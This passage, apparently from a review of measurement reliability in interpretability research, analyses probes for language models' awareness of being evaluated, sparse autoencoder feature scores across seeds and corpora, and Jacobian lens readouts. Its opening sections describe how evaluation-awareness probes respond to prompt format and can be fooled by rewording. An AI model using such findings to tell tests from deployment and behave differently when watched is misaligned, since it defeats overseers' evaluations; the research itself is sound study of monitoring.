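The testing and deployment prompts used for scoring also differ in wording, which is a weakness. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, to distinguish them, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choices" and "would" indicated testing prompts, while "write" and "message" indicated real requests. The classifier was trained on the labels and the probes were not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the result does mean that a direction can score well by responding to the format of a multiple-choice question.

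Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether a probe for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B was responding to prompt format. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages classified 94.5% of chat messages as evaluation after a language model had rewritten them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats in both classes, this error rate fell to 7.2%. However, the retrained probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because the deployment prompts in both formats came from one collection of user chats and the evaluation prompts came from other collections.

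However, some evidence suggests that probe scores can stay high when prompts are reworded. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained probes on the original prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on reworded versions of other prompts from it. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewording had lowered a model's own stated judgements to below chance. The probes were therefore not relying on exact phrases, but they had learned from the dataset's labels and could have used any difference between the classes that survives rewording, including the subject matter.

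The two classes differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction separates them to some extent. To estimate how much, Noël repeated the published procedure on the contrast set Manek had released, which has 204 questions with two answers each. For every question, Noël chose at random which answer's activation to subtract from the other, so the sign of each difference carried no meaning. Noël then averaged the differences into a direction and took the best layer, as before. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published values for the four Qwen2.5 models.

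The range covers two layouts of the prompt, one with the instruction in a system message and one with it in the user's message. Manek's released code contains both and does not record which produced the published scores. One model scored more than two standard deviations above the uninformative directions only with the system layout, and two others did so only with the user layout. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the uninformative average under both layouts (0.220 and 0.203). These results show that the scores are weak evidence that the models represent being tested, not that the models lack such a representation.

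Results were no better in a test with other prompts and a different kind of label. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. Four difference-of-means directions, each from different contrast prompts, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 over four sets of prompts. A direction built from passages of the model's own reasoning that did or did not mention being tested did somewhat better, at 0.66. The test covered only one model with an artificial habit, and the researchers built the directions on the original model before applying them to the retrained one, which may have reduced accuracy.

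### Two published claims reanalysed

Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result held after the one correction Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers raises every score, which could have created a trend with model size if larger models benefited more. Noël estimated this advantage for each of the 15 models and subtracted it. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the advantage was nearly the same for small and large models.

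"Survived" has a narrow meaning here, because Noël did not test the 15 models with other wrappers or with uninformative directions, which would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters. At a correlation of 0.600, size accounts for only 36% of the variance in the scores, a loose fit for a law meant to forecast future models. In two of the score files that the earlier studies released, the layers and the items also appear to be swapped. Reading the files as they stand reproduces the published figure, but swapping the layers and items back reverses the sign of the relationship with size. Noël takes no position on which reading is right and has written to the researchers.

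Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen family out of their main analysis. Its small models had unusually high scores, and the team suspected that Qwen models had seen evaluation data in training. Noël found that small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers. Exposure to evaluation data should raise a model's score under every wrapper, so the wording of the contrast prompts explains the high scores at least as well, though Noël's result doesn't rule out exposure.

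Manek's main claim was that the best layer in Qwen2.5 shifts from near the end of the network in smaller models to near the start in larger ones. It was at 96% and 97% of the depth in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at 2% and 3% in those with 14 and 32 billion. Manek cautiously suggested that larger models might recognise an evaluation from the overall context early in processing. Noël found that the best layer is often poorly determined, because many layers have almost the same AUROC and a small change in the items can move the peak between them. Resampling the items moved the peak across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The shift in Qwen2.5 is larger than both, so Manek may be right. But one best layer per model isn't enough to establish the shift. Each would have to be reported with how far it moves under resampling.

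### How far the numbers extend

The 0.018 comes from four models of one family, which leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ. Noël later ran all 36 wrappers on two more families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2. The coefficients below are for one wrapper and one block of items, which is why the coefficient for Qwen2.5 is 0.012.

| Family | Models | Correlation with size, by wrapper | Wrappers with a positive correlation | Model's share of variance | Eρ² | Wrapper × model as a multiple of item × model |
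|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In every family, changing the wrapper can reverse the sign of the relationship with size, and the models differ less from one another overall than in how they respond to the wrappers. The magnitudes vary too much between families for one family's figures to be applied to another. A researcher who used a single wrapper on OLMo-2 would find a positive relationship five times out of six, so the conclusion there depends much less on which wrapper is chosen. Even the highest reliability coefficient, 0.263, is far below the usual standard of 0.80.

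Combining families can make the measurement look much better than it is. With seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families on one wrapper was 0.00002. Adding the SmolLM2 family raised it to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so a difference in size looks like a difference between families.

Noël also designed the wrappers instead of sampling them from those that researchers use, and a more varied set of framings would produce a larger wrapper component. Noël answers that the correlations from both published studies fall inside the range from the 36 wrappers, but this is weak support because that range, −0.988 to +0.939, includes almost every possible correlation. A stronger test would collect contrast prompts that different groups wrote independently and run all of them on the same models.

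The estimate that about nine wrappers are enough for a coefficient of 0.80 assumes that the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest. That assumption is generous, because those scores came from single sets of contrast prompts and so include the interaction that the extra wrappers are meant to average out. With the differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wrappers reaches 0.80 without more items, and an analysis that separates the two kinds of framing calls for 56 evaluation framings. OLMo-2 needs about ten wrappers according to its own components. This estimate makes no assumption about published scores, but it also comes from only four models. Nine wrappers is therefore better read as a minimum for a family whose models clearly differ than as enough for any comparison.

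## Sparse autoencoder scores: seeds, corpora and sampled examples

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a large corpus, whereas a probe's direction comes from prompts that a researcher writes. Someone still has to explain what each SAE direction responds to and grade the explanation. The resulting score can describe a single feature, a whole SAE or a recipe for training SAEs, and its reliability depends heavily on which of these it describes.

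### Training an SAE and scoring its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + αL(z), where L(z) is a penalty for using many features. Standard SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths. TopK SAEs need no such penalty because they keep only the k largest strengths for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k per token across a batch.

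This procedure does not determine what a feature means. In automated interpretation, one model, the explainer, reads passages on which the feature is strongly active and describes the feature in one or two sentences. A second model, the scorer, tests that description on a set of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues compare four ways of doing this.

| Metric | What the scorer does | Score |
|---|---|---|
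| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature is active | Correlation between predicted and actual strength, from −1 to 1 |
| Detection | Says whether each passage activates the feature | AUROC, from 0 to 1 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | AUROC, from 0 to 1 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | Average precision, from 0 to 1, which is high if the feature is most active on passages that express the concept |

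### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues scored SAE features from two models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Each experiment used roughly 160 to 270 features and changed one step of the procedure. They varied the corpus among the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs had been trained), the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They varied the examples by drawing ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, and repeated the draw to get five samples. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and scored three paraphrases of each description alongside the original. Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

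The table gives the intraclass correlations (ICCs) for single features, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The researchers call anything below 0.50 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
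| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look too stable, but the ICCs for these two metrics on Pythia stayed near or above 0.80 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even across paraphrases. Sampling different examples reduces the reliability of simulation and purity scores the most.

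Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICCs as rankings that are less consistent than chance. A simpler explanation is that scores were high across features in some draws and low in others. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and the ICC used for draws counts such a shared shift as error. The five draws also had the same order by average score on Apertus, which suggests that each draw had something in common across features, perhaps because the random seed picked the same places in every feature's list of 100 passages. The published means and standard deviations imply that an ICC that ignored the shared shift would still be very low, at about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

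The simulation score can change a lot even when the description barely does. For Pythia feature 2208, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, and the detection score was 0.650 every time. The simulation score, however, ranged from 0.729 to −0.177. Between the draws that gave those two scores, the average over all features fell by 0.40, so a little over half of the drop was specific to this feature. Some of it is probably sampling noise in the correlation. The published simulation prompt is designed to produce one number per passage, and with ten passages the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about a third when the true correlation is zero.

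Researchers often use these scores to pick a few features for closer study or for steering a model, so the top of the ranking matters most. Two random lists of ten from the 239 Pythia features would share 0.4 features on average. Van der Ben and colleagues measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and compared it with the value expected by chance. For simulation across draws, the top-ten overlap was 0.82 times chance on Pythia and 0.97 times chance on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.09 times chance on Pythia (interval 0 to 3.21) and 0.99 times chance on Apertus. Overlap was somewhat higher for fuzzing, with two or three of the ten features in common. Across paraphrases, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features.

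Another problem with detection is its coarse scale. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers for ten active and ten inactive passages, so it moves in steps of 0.05. Within a draw, the standard deviation of scores across features was only about 0.05, so many features tie. Detection's low ICC across draws is therefore partly due to the features having similar scores. The same effect makes comparisons between nearly equal models less reliable.

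### When a corpus effect is real

A feature that responds to source code should be easier to describe from GitHub than from Wikipedia. A low ICC across corpora can therefore reflect a real property of the features, but scores from two draws of the same corpus should agree.

In van der Ben and colleagues' examples, feature 7223 on Pythia seems to represent a real and fairly general concept. Its descriptions mention bacteria and diseases on three of the corpora and computer viruses on GitHub, and its simulation scores stay between 0.69 and 0.88. Feature 3070 is harder to interpret. Its description is about products, services or technical processes on the Pile and about "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its simulation score falls from 0.81 to 0.44. The feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, or the Wikipedia passages may have been unrepresentative.

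Van der Ben and colleagues argue that much of the corpus effect is noise, since scores differ even between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of text from that of the particular sample. Each corpus contributed only one sample of 10,000 passages, and changing the corpus also changed the examples and the description. Taking two separate samples from each corpus would distinguish the two effects. The difference between corpora is noise if two samples of the Pile differ on a feature as much as the Pile and Wikipedia do, and a property of the feature if samples from the same corpus give similar scores but different corpora don't.

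Even a real corpus effect counts as error if the claim is that a feature is interpretable in general, rather than on one kind of text. The corpus also determines which features get a score. On Pythia, 258 of the sampled features had at least one activating passage in the Pile, 215 had one in Wikipedia, and 190 had one in all four corpora.

### Pipeline against architecture

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE architectures: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features so that each set can reconstruct the activation by itself. They then compared the variance due to architecture with the variance due to the other choices.

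| Share of variance (%) | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

They conclude that pipeline choices matter more than architecture, but the comparison is uneven. The corpus share for simulation on Pythia is 38%, although the average score ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora. Most of that share must therefore come from changes in individual features' scores, which largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of features. The architecture share can't include such changes, because different SAEs have different features and only their averages can be compared.

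The shares are a good reason to distrust comparisons between scores from different papers. Within one pipeline, shifts that affect all SAEs equally cancel out when their scores are compared. A single paper may still fail to tell two SAEs apart if its pipeline shifts their scores by different amounts, and the statistical model has no term for this interaction.

### The smallest trustworthy difference

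Chanin measured how much an SAE's score varies when only the evaluation seed changes. Chanin ran six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, five times each on the same SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection.

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each, and reseeding gives each score a standard deviation of σ. The gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, the gap would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ to be significant at the 5% level. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five runs. That estimate has four degrees of freedom, so 2.776 replaces 1.96 and the threshold becomes 2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

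| Metric | Mean | s | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few features using five datasets, and sae-probes does the same with 113. RAVEL edits features to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such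 as data in which all the doctors are male, then deletes the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The thresholds are rough because a metric's standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested. Averaging over several evaluation seeds lowers the thresholds. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three seeds per SAE and 1.5s with five, although the paper's text states 1.6s and 1.0s.

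A gap above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs get different scores. Researchers usually want to know whether one training recipe is better than another, and in that comparison the training seed is also a random facet.

### Training again with another seed or more data

A new training seed can give an SAE largely different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the initial weights. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than standard ones did, even when both had the same number of active features.

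Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features and the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every SAE and 10% in almost none. Smaller SAEs are more repeatable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 92% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had more features active at once.

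More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Standard SAEs had almost no such features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that failed to reappear lay in much the same subspace from one seed to the next. Two SAEs can represent the same plane with different pairs of axes, so individual features can differ between seeds even when the subspace they span is the same. The features that failed to reappear also mattered less for reconstruction and for the model's predictions.

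An SAE trained on less data can score close to one trained on much more, even when few of their features closely match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data came close to the full-data values on reconstruction and several SAEBench scores. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the full-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

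The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues picked activations that were far apart instead of picking at random, which raised the automated interpretation score in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text unlike what the language model produces have features that depend more on the seed.

In generalizability theory, features are nested within training runs. Feature 2208 of one SAE has no fixed counterpart in an SAE from another run, so researchers can't cross features with training seeds without first matching the features, and some will have no match. Whole SAEs can be compared across seeds without this matching.

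### Four recipes and three training seeds

Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. The variants differed in how many nested sets each training step used. Nine snapshots of each run gave 108 scores per metric. Chanin divided the variance in these scores into variance between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots of the same run.

Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance, the level Chanin treats as a clear signal, in only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. The others are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For automated interpretation the share was 16%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence. For sparse probing with one feature, differences between variants accounted for 5% of the variance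 and differences between training seeds for 71%. On nine of the metrics, a different variant won under each seed. Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if winners were random, so the result illustrates the problem but adds little evidence for it.

Even seven may be too many, and six is a safer count. Chanin chose the 20% level by simulating scores with independent noise, and a variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. But real snapshots from the same run share a training seed, so their errors aren't independent. If all the noise came from training seeds, truly equal variants would have a share of about 25% on average. When each of the 12 runs is treated as a single observation, the published shares give a p-value of about 0.1 for RAVEL's disentangle score and around 0.01 for the two versions of sae-probes.

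When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, most metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. The average was 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants, which were a harder test because they were very similar. Published work on SAEs often compares variants with similarly small differences.

### Metrics tested against known features

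None of this shows whether a higher score means a better SAE. To test that, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE had 4,096 features, so it could be expected to learn only the most common quarter of the directions. Chanin measured true quality by how closely the learned directions matched the known ones.

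Sparse probing did reasonably well. For single known features that the SAE had enough capacity to learn, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many SAE features the classifier could use. However, the score saturates. With 16 features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP failed to track SAE quality at its standard setting of ten deleted features, with a correlation of −0.03. It tracked quality better on features that the SAE had no room for, where a good metric should find nothing. SCR's correlation with quality was 0.65 at the same setting but −0.64 with 500 deleted features, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with ten deleted features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR scores at this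 setting also fell during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

This test couldn't include automated interpretation, because artificial activations have no text to describe. In another test, Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder so that each feature had the wrong output direction. The automated interpretation score was 0.790 both before and after. Sparse probing and sae-probes scores didn't change either, because all three metrics use only the encoder. A high score on any of them is therefore not evidence that adding a feature's direction to the model's activations would have the described effect. TPP, SCR and RAVEL scores all fell sharply, so these metrics do detect this fault, although they performed worst elsewhere.

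### Steady averages, unsteady features

Chanin and van der Ben and colleagues seem to disagree about automated interpretation. In Chanin's reseeding test, the score had a standard deviation of only 0.5% of its mean, while van der Ben and colleagues found that another draw of examples gives a largely different ranking. However, Chanin's score is an average over 1,000 features of an SAE, and the ranking is of single features. If F is the number of features in the average, the error variance due to the draw is

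σ²_d + σ²_fd/F

Here σ²_d is the variance of shifts that all features share, and σ²_fd is the variance of changes specific to each feature, including noise. The second term almost disappears with 1,000 features but is not reduced for a single feature.

Van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores on Apertus were stable when averaged over features but unreliable for single features. The average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, with a standard deviation of 0.3% of the mean, while the ICC for single features was 0.071. SAEBench's automated interpretation is a task similar to detection, in which the scorer predicts which passages activate a feature. Simulation scores have large shifts that are shared across features, so including more features would not have steadied their average.

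Chanin's results also give a rough estimate of the error in one feature's score. The 0.5% comes from drawing 1,000 new features each time. With the same 1,000 features, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, or 0.2% of the mean. If the errors are independent between features, the error in one feature's score is √1,000 × 0.002, or about 0.06. For comparison, in a smaller version of the benchmark the real SAE scored only 0.10 higher than one with random weights.

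An SAE's average score can therefore be precise enough to compare it with another SAE even when its individual feature scores are too noisy to rank the features. Scoring more features makes the average more precise, but a more precise score for a single feature requires more draws for that feature. Based on the detection ICCs, reaching a reliability of 0.80 for single features would take about 19 draws per feature on Pythia and 53 on Apertus.

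## Lens readouts: fitting corpora and vocabulary subsets

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also comes from a corpus, but researchers compute it as an average over texts instead of training it, so it has no starting weights or training seed. Its scores still vary with the texts in the average and the vocabulary tokens that count toward the score.

### How a lens turns an activation into words

Write h_ℓ,t for the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and W_U for the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-lens at layer ℓ by a matrix J_ℓ, which they apply to the activation before normalising it and multiplying it by W_U:

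J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ,t) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ,t))

E denotes the average of the derivative, a matrix called a Jacobian, over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and all texts in the fitting corpus. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector.

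Gurnee and colleagues' default corpus has 1,000 texts, each 128 tokens long, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. Averaging the Jacobians over these texts is meant to keep what a direction does in general and remove what it does in one context. Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that the average is informative only where the Jacobians of individual texts agree. Suppose a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens shows no connection between that direction and the word. If another direction raises the score of "London" in English texts and of the Chinese word for London in Chinese texts, the mix of languages in the corpus determines which word the lens shows.

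### The original sweep over corpus size

Gurnee and colleagues tested their lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as Mars when the answer is "red". A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens in at least one layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that always ranking the concept first gives a score of 1.

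The J-lens was fitted on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with corpora of 1 to 1,000 prompts. With as few as 10 prompts, it beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, an older method that trains a map at each layer to match the model's final output. More data brought modest improvements. Neither restricting the kind of text nor leaving some positions out of the average gave a meaningful improvement.

These results support the default as a way to get a good average score, but they don't show that two corpora give the same readouts. Two lenses that each recover the concept on 60% of prompts might succeed on exactly the same prompts, or they might both succeed on only 20% and disagree on the other 80%. The distinction matters because researchers often use a lens to interpret a single transcript, relying on the top few words at a particular position.

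### Refitting on another language

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted J-lenses on English and on Chinese web text, applied them to the same activations from 80 prompts, and counted how often a readout's top token differed between the English and Chinese fits. On Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted lenses on two separate sets of 100 texts in each language, which shows how much refitting changes the readouts when the language stays the same.

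| Lenses compared (Ministral-3-8B) | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Averaged over the layers, lenses fitted on different languages disagree on about 79% of prompts, and refits in the same language disagree on about 5%. The 79% includes some slice variation, because lenses in different languages are also fitted on different slices of text. After subtracting the 5% for slice variation, about 94% of the disagreement between languages is due to language. Drawing more texts of the same kind can reduce only the remaining 6% or so.

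The results on Qwen3.5-9B were similar. English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts with 100 fitting texts, and on 54% to 79% with 300. English and German lenses disagreed on 80% of prompts at the earliest layer tested and 29% at the latest. He and colleagues did not refit lenses within a language on Qwen, so these figures can't be compared with slice variation. However, the small change between 100 and 300 texts suggests that slice variation isn't the main cause of the disagreement.

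The language of the fitting corpus can change the conclusion drawn from a lens. Gurnee et al. found English words in the lens while a model processed a Chinese prompt, and took this as evidence that the model was computing in English. But on 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens, though the activations were identical. The language of the readout is therefore weak evidence of the language the model computes in. To check claims that a model knows it is being tested, He et al. similarly suggest varying how often the fitting corpus discusses oversight.

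Much of the disagreement between lenses is between different words for the same thing. He et al. trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U, which splits each token's score into contributions from features that many tokens share. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese name, and the same feature contributed most to both scores. When the two lenses' top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both in 60% to 61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. A metric that counted translations as the same answer would therefore show a smaller corpus effect. However, grouping tokens by feature makes the result depend on the choice of autoencoder. On a smaller Qwen model, a newly trained autoencoder recovered only 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier autoencoders had agreed on.

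### Stable summaries and unstable readouts

Other refitting studies look more reassuring because they measured summaries of the lens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, fitted lenses on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether tokens with similar J-lens vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. A single prompt was enough to show a broad division between early and late layers, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the pattern with 1,000.

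These comparisons were all between layers of the same lens, so they can't measure how well lenses from different fitting sets agree. CKA also stays the same if all the vectors at one layer rotate together, so two lenses could have the same pattern across layers and still give different top tokens. The result supports claims about where the layers divide, and a small fitting set may be enough for those.

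Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, measured both a lens and a score computed from it. Theirs is a different kind of lens, designed for judging how different two images look. It consists of the 64 directions, out of 384, to which the output of an image-processing network is most sensitive on average. They measured the overlap between two sets of directions, which is 1 if the sets span the same subspace and about 0.17 if they span random ones.

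| Images used for fitting | Overlap with the 100-image lens | Average correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.913 |
| 25 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| 50 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.913 |

Replacing about eight of the 64 directions with directions outside the original subspace would give an overlap of 0.877. The correlation with human judgements changed by less than 0.001. In a separate test, lenses fitted on a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the final lens. Lenses fitted on two disjoint halves of the images had overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963 with the full lens, but the full lens was fitted on both halves, so the two half-lenses probably agree less with each other.

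Saini and colleagues also split the error in their estimate as a D study does. With n images and P random probes per image, the error variance is V_content/n + V_probe/(nP), where V_content is the variance between images and V_probe is the variance due to the probes. They counted 400 crops from 100 photographs as 400 independent images, which probably makes the first term too small, because crops of one photograph tend to be alike. Their numbers also may not apply to the J-lens, because they square each Jacobian before averaging, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling as they do in the J-lens.

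Summary statistics can also make a usable lens appear unusable. Wang and Reid gave Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They used a lens to carry an activation forward 39 layers, a distance at which the lens matched the model's top output token only 2% of the time. The word "Italy" still appeared in the readout. In Ouro, a model that runs the same layers four times, a lens that spanned two of these loops preserved the overall activation better, with a cosine of 0.31 to 0.45 instead of 0.19, but "Italy" no longer appeared. The riddle is only one example, but it shows that overall similarity can fail to indicate whether a particular concept survives.

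Wang and Reid followed the original recipe and checked convergence by measuring how far the running average moved as they added texts. This check understates the sampling error. If individual Jacobians typically lie a distance s from their mean, the nth text moves the average by about s/n, but the standard error of the average is s/√n. At 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 32 times as large as the last step, so the running average will appear to settle even though a fresh sample of texts could give a noticeably different average.

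### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

The logit lens outperformed the J-lens in an independent test on two small models from 2019. The tester fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Refitting the J-lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences made almost no difference.

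The fitting set was much smaller than the default of 1,000 prompts, but that probably isn't the main explanation, since 10 prompts were enough on Sonnet 4.5. The choice of metric matters more. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and they regard this as an advantage because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts rather than upcoming output. The GPT-2 test did not measure intermediate concepts. It did find that the J-lens was worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to explain because the fitting procedure averages over effects on later positions.

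On GPT-2, leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the average when fitting the J-lens improved the typical rank of the correct token at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the J-lens still lost the comparison. The standard code leaves out the first 16. Huang and Wang report that Yan and colleagues recovered more intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B when they averaged over only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians.

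The J-lens has done better on Qwen than on GPT-2. Wang and Reid, who recovered "Italy" on Qwen, used the full 1,000 sequences. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also replicated the method on Qwen. But the GPT-2 and Qwen studies differ in model size, fitting corpus and metric. A cleaner comparison would test both model families on intermediate concepts with the same fitting texts.

### Sampling part of the vocabulary

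Some lens metrics are plain averages over tokens. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, compared two lenses by the cosine between their vectors for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary. A researcher could estimate this from a random subset. If the values have a standard deviation S across the vocabulary, the standard error of an average over m of V tokens is

(S/√m) · √(1 − m/V)

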